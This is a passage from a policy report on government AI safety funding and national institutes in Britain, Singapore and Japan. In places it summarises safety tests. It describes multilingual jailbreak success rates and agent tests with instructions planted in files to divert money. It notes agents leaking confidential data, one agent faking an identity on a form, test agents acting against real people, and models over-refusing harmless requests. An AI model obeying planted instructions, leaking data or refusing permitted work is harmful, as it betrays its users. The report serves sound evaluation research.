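Pay will matter for whoever comes next, even if it wasn't why Irving left. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership, while Resolution promises salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. Britain can afford to pay its best researchers much more, since paying 100 technical staff the full £145,000 would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's budget before the October increase. The obstacles are civil service pay policy and the political difficulty of paying a 25-year-old more than the prime minister.

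The move may benefit alignment research as a whole. The researchers are continuing their work with more money, and the government helped bring some of them together. AISI has also kept up its output without them, as the December report shows. But the work is now based in Berkeley, and Resolution doesn't plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced people. That leaves more of the training to universities and public institutes, which risk losing the people they train.

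The cancelled round also hurts people who never worked at AISI. A researcher who narrowly missed out in February had good reason to improve the proposal and wait for the summer. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the average of £450,000 would cost about £18 million, less than a sixth of the new £120 million. Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of them, but AISI has already identified them, and a second round would be one of the easier ways to spend the money well. AISI needs a permanent grants team to run one, so that a fund no longer stops when a few scientists leave.

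### Proofs from ARIA and chips from Nvidia

Besides AISI, Britain has a second public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the DARPA model. Its budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. ARIA announced its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with £59 million, according to Transformer. The programme has more than twice the Alignment Project's total funding and supports one broad approach instead of 60 separate projects.

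The aim is to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a particular setting. For a system that balances an electricity grid, for example, engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overloaded line. Before the AI system acts, it has to supply a proof that its plan stays within those limits. A separate checker, simple enough to trust, accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to understand the AI system itself.

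This avoids Großmann's problem of checking a whole neural network, because the checker examines only the plan. The hard part is building the model of the world, since a proof about the grid is worthless if the model leaves out a fault that matters. Engineers may be able to write a good enough model for a power grid, but it is hard to imagine what the model would contain for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything they like. ARIA's approach therefore seems most promising for machines with a narrow job, although the Alignment Project's backers also hope to extend mathematical assurance to more general systems.

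On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years, the largest recent contribution to British safety research. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), the recipients include Imperial College and two research programmes, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). They will study the safety of AI agents, the security of openly available models and defences against real attacks. Trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) also links the pledge to AISI's work on testing agents.

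The $50 million a year is more than half of AISI's planned annual budget before the October increase. Its practical value depends on the price that Nvidia and its partners put on an hour of computing. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, it would buy 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips all year. University groups could do a great deal with that many chips, though they are only about one ten-thousandth of the world's stock. When Nvidia made the pledge, it had not settled which British cloud companies would supply the computing, or on what terms.

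Those terms should specify who chooses the projects. Nvidia has less reason than OpenAI to mind if researchers find a fault in a particular model, but it sells the chips that all the developers use, and research that led governments to restrict large training runs would hurt its sales. Alongside the pledge, it announced plans to invest in five British startups, in fields such as drug discovery and quantum computing that have little to do with AI safety. The pledge doesn't cover salaries, so the universities will have to find money for the researchers who use the chips. Public grants would be a good way to fund them, but AISI has stopped running the programme best suited to provide those grants.

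## Why build centres in more countries, and what a centre needs

AI Forge pays only American universities. Britain's Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries, but the winners work in eight. Governments elsewhere that want this research done at home will mostly have to pay for it themselves, and many would be starting from very little.

### Where the research happens now

The newest count by country is *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024.

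| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 4% |

Singapore isn't in the top ten by number of articles but has 3% of the most-cited ones. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten by either measure. Indian articles average 13 citations against 48 for American ones, though this may partly be because so many of the Indian articles are recent.

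To make the count, staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to test simple rules, such as keyword matches. They then used the rules to label a much larger set and trained a classifier on it. ETO chose a broad definition of safety research that includes bias and explainability, so many of the roughly 56,000 articles have little to do with frontier models. ETO's *Documentation* sets out how countries get credit, which depends on where authors work, so an Indian researcher at Stanford counts as American. The count misses articles published only in Chinese, secret military work and unpublished company research. The country figures also leave out articles that don't name the authors' institutions.

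ETO's previous edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the American share at 30%. The fall to 21% may not be real, because ETO has since changed its data on where authors work (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*).

China produced about 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States 12%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). But in ETO's count of safety articles, China has little more than half the American total. The Chinese-language articles missing from that count probably explain some of the gap, but it would take a lot of them to close it.

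### Reasons to spread out

Some good researchers can't move to where the jobs are. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that mid-career people often can't move as easily as recent graduates can. The post is mainly about North American cities, but moving to another country is harder still. Milli Chronicle (2026) reports that changes to the American H-1B work visa have made it harder for companies to bring in staff from abroad. AISI can sponsor visas for almost any nationality in its technical jobs, but some of these jobs need a security clearance, which usually requires having lived in Britain for at least two years.

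More centres would also protect the field when one government withdraws support. AISI cancelled its second grant round, and American science funding is set to shrink. If two countries each had a 20% chance of closing their programmes in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of losing both would be 4%. In practice the chance would be higher, because governments influence each other. The British and American institutes, for example, dropped "safety" from their names within about four months of each other.

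Legislators need advisers who understand both the technology and the country. In July 2026 a committee of the Philippine House of Representatives invited SAIPH, a local AI safety group, to advise on a proposed AI law. SAIPH suggested an institute to audit AI systems and set standards, according to *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a post by an engineer in Tokyo. A researcher in London would be much less likely to know which Philippine agency could do that work, or to be available when the bill changed.

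A centre in a third country may also give American and Chinese scientists somewhere to meet. They already work together a little. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examines a sample of papers on AI bias, of which 13 had both American and Chinese authors and 29 had both American and British authors. But a centre abroad only helps scientists who can travel to it. A businessman with Chinese customers told Fortune (2026) that researchers at some of those companies can't leave China without telling the government, so those companies hire local staff in Singapore.

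### Safety in ten languages

Companies do most of their safety training and testing in English, so a model might be less safe in other languages. National institutes and government offices tested this together, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Singapore's institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU.

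They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations. A third model judged whether each answer was relevant and safe, and human reviewers could overrule it.

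On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. English wasn't always the safest language, and on privacy the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

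The exercise was at least as useful for what it revealed about testing. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often passed answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful instructions. The Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about pirating T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work as a test in Canada, where the copyright has expired. Most of the results come from a single run, and the two models tested were already old when the institutes published the results.

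The best newer models have much smaller safety gaps between languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models. They gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the first group, but the small open model Llama 3.1-8B was 17.4 percentage points worse there. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 both in English and across four languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across the four.

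A model can also fail by being too cautious. Lee and colleagues found that models refused more requests, including harmless ones, in Korean than in English, sometimes about twice as many. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in 12 South Asian languages, safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time, partly because models refused harmless requests.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside small open models for the cause. They averaged a model's internal state over harmful English requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result, *r*ₑ, is a direction in the model's internal numbers that marks a request as one to refuse. They calculated the same difference, *r*ₗ, for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and then the share of the English signal that carried over:

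share = (*r*ₗ · *r*ₑ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ)

A share of 100% would mean that the whole signal carried over. The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. Hausa requests in Qwen2.5 kept about 1% of the signal, while Swahili requests in Llama, the main exception, kept 27%. The experiment measured internal signals rather than answers, so it doesn't show how often the models would have complied.

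Language is therefore a good reason to test small, cheap models locally, but it gives less reason to expect frontier models to give dangerous answers abroad. A company could hire native speakers without a new centre, but a local team is more likely to know what the law allows and how people phrase a request, which helps in deciding what to test.

### Objections

Twenty new centres could spend much of their money repeating each other's experiments. Some repetition would help, because the field relies so much on single runs, and Japan and Australia reran parts of the joint test on their own systems. The institutes also avoided a lot of waste by having Singapore run the tests while the others contributed languages. Still, researchers who work near each other learn faster. *There should be more AI safety hubs* accepts this, but argues that too much concentration leads to groupthink and that the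 different priorities of London and the San Francisco Bay Area have improved the work in both. That seems a better argument for a few substantial centres than for dozens of tiny ones.

The shortage of experienced supervisors is harder to overcome. According to *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, the people doing this work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", and most of them have other jobs. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes sending an expert to start a hub over three to six months and then mentor it remotely. That could be enough to open an office and run a course. But a doctoral student needs a supervisor to go over disappointing results every week for years, and a new centre that can't recruit a few such supervisors should probably wait.

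Graduates may also leave. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* says that no middle-sized Asian country can match American or Chinese pay for AI researchers. If a fifth of a team left each year, about a third of the original members would remain after five years. Researchers who move to safety jobs abroad are still useful to the world, but less so to the ministry that paid for their training. The same post argues that a country can keep people by specialising in an ambitious problem and making clear what it wants solved. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

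Outside funders may bring their own priorities. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by African researchers and practitioners, lists election deepfakes, lost jobs and dependence on foreign technology among the continent's main risks. It argues that African views have had too little influence on the global debate. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian author, argues that the region should adapt Northern ideas about catastrophic risk instead of copying them. Local researchers should choose most of the agenda, and a funder can make that a condition of the grant. Catastrophic risk interests local people too. The writer who counted Africa's researchers on two hands reports that people at training events ask why nobody had told them about it before.

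Safety methods might also reach careless developers, who could use them to make a reckless product easier to sell. But some spread is desirable. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks in Albanian succeeded 0.3% of the time against one open model and 25.8% against another of similar size, and the public would gain if the second developer copied the first. This argument doesn't extend to methods of attack. AISI's own test agents acted against real people in 2026, despite the institute's money and experience, so a new centre shouldn't begin with tests of hacking or weapons skills.

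### What a centre needs

A centre needs several senior researchers so that it can keep working if one leaves. AISI carried on after losing much of its alignment leadership within a few months, but a team of 25 with only one experienced scientist would be in serious trouble if that person left.

A centre also needs a host. A university has students, a payroll and a tradition of publishing, while a government body can handle secrets more easily. A new nonprofit can hire quickly but has to build its own reputation and administration.

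The safest plan is to start with open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Oppong and colleagues worked on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Access to a frontier model depends on the company that made it, and *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* argues that Asia's middle-sized countries have no computing power to bargain with.

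*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) notes that researchers in poorer countries lack labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked as safe or harmful, as well as computing power. A centre should therefore budget for native speakers to label data as well as for chips.

A centre's funding should be secure for about five years, roughly the length of a doctorate. Someone in government should also be waiting for its results, ideally an official who asked the research question and has to respond to the findings. Otherwise the centre may do good science that never affects a decision.

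### A budget for 25 people

The example below is for a centre that pays London salaries. The senior salaries come from an AISI advert on the jobs site IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, which offers £125,000 to £135,000 at one level and £145,000 at the next. The other salaries come from adverts by The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a British research institute that pays research associates £45,505 to £51,465 and senior research associates £57,000 to £58,482. Where there is a range, the table uses a figure near the middle.

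The computing price is $3.39 an hour for an H100 chip, the market median in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026). The exchange rate is $4 to £3. The staff numbers, number of chips and remaining costs are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 at £145,000 | £145,000 |
| Team leaders | 4 at £130,000 | £520,000 |
| Experienced researchers and engineers | 8 at £58,000 | £464,000 |
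| Junior researchers | 8 at £48,500 | £388,000 |
| Policy, finance and office staff | 4 at £48,500 | £194,000 |
| Pensions and payroll taxes | 30% of salaries | £513,000 |
| Computing | 64 H100 chips, running all year | £1,425,000 |
| Paid use of company models | Fixed sum | £200,000 |
| Translators and human reviewers | Fixed sum | £100,000 |
| Rent, travel and equipment | £15,000 a person | £375,000 |
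| Host's charges and a reserve | 10% of everything above | £432,000 |
| **Total** | | **£4,756,000** |

That is about $6.3 million, or 8% of AISI's £60 million. Five years would cost about £24 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project. The 64 chips would fill eight standard servers, enough to study several large open models at once but far too few to train a frontier model.

Computing is the large cost that is hardest to predict. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives Amazon's October 2026 list price as $5.97 an hour, which would raise the total by about £1.2 million. A one-year contract at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour would save nearly £500,000, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that this price had already risen almost 40% in five months. A centre with a fixed grant should sign a long contract early or keep a larger reserve.

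The £58,000 salary for experienced researchers may also be too low, because AI companies would offer them far more. Raising those eight salaries to £125,000 would add about £770,000 to the cost.

Moving the centre to a cheaper country would cut its total cost by only about 16% if pay for everyone except the director and team leaders were half the London level, because chips and famous scientists cost much the same everywhere. A poorer country could save more by sharing a computing cluster with its neighbours.

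## Singapore: a centre inside a university

Singapore made an existing research centre its national AI safety institute. On 22 May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre already had a host, a director and more than three years of funding left.

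### A grant for something else

The government had announced the centre in June 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Its subject was "trust technologies", such as tools for protecting privacy, sharing data safely and proving identity online, according to *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, from the economic development agency EDB. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which administers public research money, gave it S$50 million starting on 1 October 2022. In the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, executive director Lam Kwok Yan says the money was for five years. That is S$10 million a year, or about US$7.7 million at S$1.30 to the US dollar.

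This is a little more than the $6.3 million a year that a 25-person centre would cost at London salaries. But the Digital Trust Centre also has to fund research at other universities, help companies turn ideas into products, and train 100 people for research and development. The government gives no figure for AI safety alone, so the institute may be much smaller than the grant could support. The institute's website doesn't give a staff count. Judging by the lists of contributors, about a dozen people in Singapore worked on each of the large joint tests.

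According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA handles policy and relations with foreign institutes, and shares the technical testing with the university centre. The researchers therefore have officials waiting for their results, which many university groups lack. But IMDA also exists to grow Singapore's technology and media industries, which gives it some reason to prefer research on how companies can adopt AI safely to research suggesting that they should wait.

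The institute started with four broad areas: testing, safe model design and deployment, content assurance, and governance. It now concentrates on testing AI agents and testing models in different languages, and also studies social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. This focus seems sensible for a small institute in a multilingual country, though it leaves most interpretability and alignment research to others.

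If the five years began with the first funding, the grant will run out in September 2027. The most likely source of new money is the government's plan, announced in January 2026, to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research from 2025 to 2030. That is about twice what the government invested between 2019 and 2023, according to JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*. The plan will pay for new research centres, with responsible AI among their priorities, but MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, gives no separate amount for safety. Under the one-third rule, safety would get about S$67 million a year. Even if all of the Digital Trust Centre's S$10 million counts as safety research, it amounts to 5% of the plan's yearly average.

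### Testing agents with other countries

The joint multilingual test that Singapore led needed more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The institute added them to Moonshot, its free testing software, so that anyone could repeat the test, as Vij and colleagues explain. The same group of countries then moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while AISI led those on hacking.

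*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and an agent passed only by refusing. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an attacker's instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one included a password.

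The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%, far below the results for chatbots. These figures exaggerate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such practical failures. Low scores therefore partly reflect incompetence, and a more competent agent might do more harm.

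Two other models judged the results, less reliably than in the chatbot test. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of the tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The agents also sometimes noticed that the test wasn't real. One invented an identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. Researchers can't easily tell what that agent would have done with a real form.

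Singapore and South Korea followed this with a smaller and better test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in routine office work, with no attacker involved. In one task, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes included a private reminder to decide whether to sue the other company. A safe agent would send the reminder only to colleagues.

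Each institute designed six tasks and built its own system for running all 12. Three unnamed agents attempted every task ten times on each system. The researchers left a safety question unscored if the agent never took the risky step, because an agent that doesn't send an email can't leak data in it, and they recorded how often this happened. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent completed the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely.

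| Tasks | Agent | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Agents that completed a task correctly did not always protect sensitive data. In a task about a late laptop, a customer pressed for confidential details of the supplier. On Singapore's system, agents A and C met every criterion for correctness, but neither handled the data fully safely in any run.

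Five of the six pairs of scores in the table are within five percentage points, which is more encouraging than Baek and colleagues' emphasis on how hard it was to reproduce each other's scores. The exception is agent B on Singapore's tasks. It handled data safely in 100% of the runs on one system and 98.3% on the other, so nearly all of the gap came from how often it did the task correctly. This is good evidence for having two countries run the same test. But the institutes withheld the agents' names, which makes the findings much less useful to a company deciding which agent to trust with its email.

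IMDA also runs contests in which people try to break AI systems. In January 2026, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that the applications were far more secure in English than in the Southeast Asian languages for which they had been trained. A business therefore needs to test its AI product in each language its customers use, even if the underlying model is safe in all of them.

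### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore is better known in the field for a document about what to research. On 26 April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, and on 8 May it published the result. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the field into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of harm, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
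- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result.
- Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it goes wrong.

A committee of eight scientists wrote a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and lists of priorities from bodies such as AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST. They sent it to all the participants and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. The participants gave their own views and didn't commit their employers to anything. "Consensus" here means that the drafters kept to points with broad support, which is much easier to achieve than a signed agreement between governments.

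The 2025 document's most useful idea is that rivals can share some safety work without losing much. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. Similarly, an American and a Chinese developer could both benefit from an agreed threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The idea works less well for research that also makes models more capable, and the document doesn't settle which projects those are.

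A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of control. They made it a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them. This area includes patching vulnerable software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

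The new edition is also more useful to funders. For hacking, it calls for harder tests and better tools for defenders. For child sexual abuse images, it says the science is fairly mature and the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can remove. A ministry could reasonably conclude that getting companies to use existing methods would achieve more than another general research grant on that problem. But neither edition estimates what its priorities would cost or comes with money to pursue them.

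### What the nonprofits add

Nonprofit groups did much of the work on the 2026 document. Staff from Beijing-based Concordia AI and the American Future of Life Institute helped IMDA coordinate the writing and run the secretariat. Three people from the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local nonprofit, also contributed, as did a researcher from Neo Research, which the list of contributors links to the hub.

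A nonprofit can also raise subjects that a government would rather avoid. The Consensus leaves out policy research, but in September 2026 the hub's founder published an article on how Singapore could help pace AI development, according to The Business Times' *Miro Plueckebaum* page. IMDA would find that argument awkward to make while the country is trying to attract AI companies, but an independent group can make it and still know the officials who would have to act on it.

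### How neutral the ground is

The two meetings are good evidence that Singapore can bring American and Chinese researchers together. The 2025 meeting included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. People from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and a Chinese government research institute joined in 2026. The 14-member steering committee had five members from organisations based in China, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada.

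No US federal agency appears on either list of contributors. This is a serious gap, because the American government matters most for turning shared research priorities into shared rules. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The proposal won't get far if its only American support comes from professors.

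There has also been much less practical cooperation than discussion. Neither the American nor the Chinese government took part in the joint tests of chatbots and agents. The closest thing to shared work was the first contest that IMDA organised, in November 2024, with Humane Intelligence, a New York nonprofit. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that participants came from nine Asian countries, including China. They spent three days attacking a chatbot together, which is a modest start and far short of a permanent laboratory where Americans and Chinese study the same frontier model.

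Neutrality may explain less of Singapore's success than its supporters think. The International Dialogues on AI Safety had already brought Chinese and Western scientists together in 2023 without Singapore as host. Singapore added a government willing to organise the meetings, take note of the results and invite companies.

Singapore's closest public ties to AI developers are with American companies. In June 2026, it agreed with Microsoft to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, Anthropic opened a Singapore office and signed a memorandum promising technical exchanges to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). These exchanges could be anything from seminars to tests of unreleased models. If Singapore gets real access to the models,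 a similar arrangement with a Chinese developer would be a much stronger test of its neutrality than another conference.

### What other countries could copy

Few countries have Singapore's advantages. EDB's *Singapore invests S$37 billion in RIE2030 research plan* reports that sum for research and innovation in the latest five-year plan. The Digital Trust Centre's S$10 million a year is about 0.14% of the average annual budget. Singapore also has strong universities, a government that can easily coordinate them, and enough business with both superpowers to interest companies from each. A poorer country that announced its own global consensus would probably struggle to attract the same people.

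Giving the job to an existing centre is much easier for other governments to copy. It requires a university group with some relevant skills and a ministry that will use the results. The danger is that the centre gets a new title but no new money, and its staff relabel their existing work. A government could avoid this by setting aside part of the grant for AI safety and publishing the amount, which Singapore hasn't done.

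A country can also contribute without a large institute of its own. For the joint test of agents, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and Singapore ran the tasks on two models in nine languages.

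## Japan, South Korea and India: three ways to set up a national institute

Singapore made an existing university centre its national institute. Japan and South Korea each put theirs inside a larger public agency, while India chose to spread the work among universities and other partners. The Japanese government has been unusually open about its institute's funding, staff and shortcomings.

### Japan: twelve ministries and thirty people

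Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of the Japan AI Safety Institute in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024. The government could move fast because it used an existing body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), and didn't pass a founding law. J-AISI (2026), the institute's overview, now gives IPA's English name as the Innovation Platform Agency. The industry ministry and the Digital Agency oversee IPA, and ten other ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, along with four national research bodies. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

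With this many members, the institute can learn about AI problems in hospitals, farming and defence and draw on scientists it doesn't have to hire, but it is also slow. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules for handling information, and whose many layers of governance make it hard to respond promptly. Britain's AISI, by contrast, belongs to a single ministry.

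In March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. Its report attributes this to a shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay. Like AISI, it has no regulatory power. *Post Election Japan*, on the legal news site JD Supra, explains that it can't fine a company or approve a product.

### Mostly guides and tests

The institute mostly produces guidance for companies. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems, attacking them in tests, checking the quality of their data, responding to incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. These may well help a manufacturer that is buying its first AI agent, but none of them is alignment or interpretability research.

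The institute's more technical work includes a free evaluation tool, released with test data in September 2025, and a paper cataloguing known attacks on AI systems. It has also done joint legal research with Kyoto University on how conformity assessment, which checks products against a standard, could provide evidence that an AI law is working.

The government's own assessment of the institute is the harshest. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, April 2026), a Cabinet Office paper, concludes that the institute has lacked the people and money to build its own tools or run its own evaluations, and has produced only guides. NEC and other contractors built the evaluation tool that the institute published under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics, a partner, made the Japanese safety data that the institute shared with other countries. AISI had not examined any models for backdoors, which are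 hidden faults that an attacker can trigger.

The paper argues for strengthening the institute, so the Cabinet Office had a reason to stress its weaknesses. Still, the examples are specific. Hiring a contractor is a good way to get software, but staff who didn't build a test are less likely to notice when its results are wrong. In the ten-language test that Singapore led, the automated judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers, and the institute needs someone who can work out why.

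Japan has public research closer to interpretability, but its funding goes through the education ministry. For fiscal 2026, the ministry requested ¥2.79 billion (about $19 million) for research on the transparency and reliability of generative AI models, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. The request for the institute and related bodies to work on the security of AI agents was ¥680 million, about a quarter as much. The transparency research makes up about 1.5% of the ministries' total AI request of ¥188.9 billion, which excludes some items with no stated amount.

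Another partner, the communications research institute NICT, is developing a platform that continually tests AI models with borderline questions. In October 2026 it announced plans with Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet to start operating the platform in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The project is sensible because a fixed list of questions becomes less useful once developers have trained their models on it. The project also makes it less clear that the national institute needs a large laboratory of its own. The institute could decide what Japan needs to know and pay existing laboratories to find out. The Cabinet Office says it has not yet managed to direct their work in this way.

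### Sixty, a hundred or two hundred staff

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, like Britain's. A committee of the governing party had asked for 60 as a first step. The Cabinet Office's draft roadmap starts with 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and ends with 100 by fiscal 2028, half the prime minister's target. Britain may be further ahead by then, since the roadmap says Britain's AISI is aiming for 300.

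Part of the growth to 60 will come from civil servants on loan. In April the Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to send 13 officials for one or two years each. Three would help run the institute, one would deal with institutes abroad, five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three on security, and one on a survey of AI use. But an official who leaves after a year or two, just after learning how to test a model, is a poor substitute for a permanent specialist. The institute is also hiring researchers and engineers. The governing party's committee wanted it to be free to pay more than civil service salaries, which would probably do more good than the loans.

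The institute's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million ($2.5 million at ¥150 to the dollar) from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. In the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, the government set aside ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) to strengthen the institute, about 23 times as much.

The second sum is about $2 million for every person the institute employed, far more than so few people could spend on their own research. Much of it will therefore go to outside organisations. A plan from the industry ministry, 経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), sets out the route for one part of the programme. The Cabinet Office transfers money to the industry ministry, which gives it to IPA, which hires companies. By March 2027 they should deliver:

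- one guide to developing and using the latest AI systems, such as agents
- one tool for assessing those systems' particular risks
- three sets of training and test data
- one evaluation program
- a scheme for certifying AI systems.

The companies could deliver everything on this list without making any AI system safer. The ministry's ultimate goal is to increase private investment in AI, which is easier to measure than safety but could rise for many other reasons. A better target would be the number of serious faults that the new tests find and developers then fix.

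村上 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, presents the institute's project to build a national benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI. The planned subjects include bias, information leaks, jailbreaking, agents and robots. The benchmark could be valuable because Japanese companies need tests that reflect their own language and laws, and no American developer is likely to write them all.

In July 2026 the government promised again to strengthen the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) calls for it to evaluate frontier models that might threaten national security, and for ministries to use the results when they revise their rules. The government also promised more technical staff, but the plan's passage on the institute gives no number. By then the institute had reorganised its six teams into three, including one for evaluation and research.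 Its cooperation agreement with Anthropic, signed in October 2025, covers sharing information about evaluations and developing tests. The Cabinet Office's summary of the agreement doesn't mention access to unreleased models, which the institute would need to do the work AISI does.

### South Korea: a law and six evaluators

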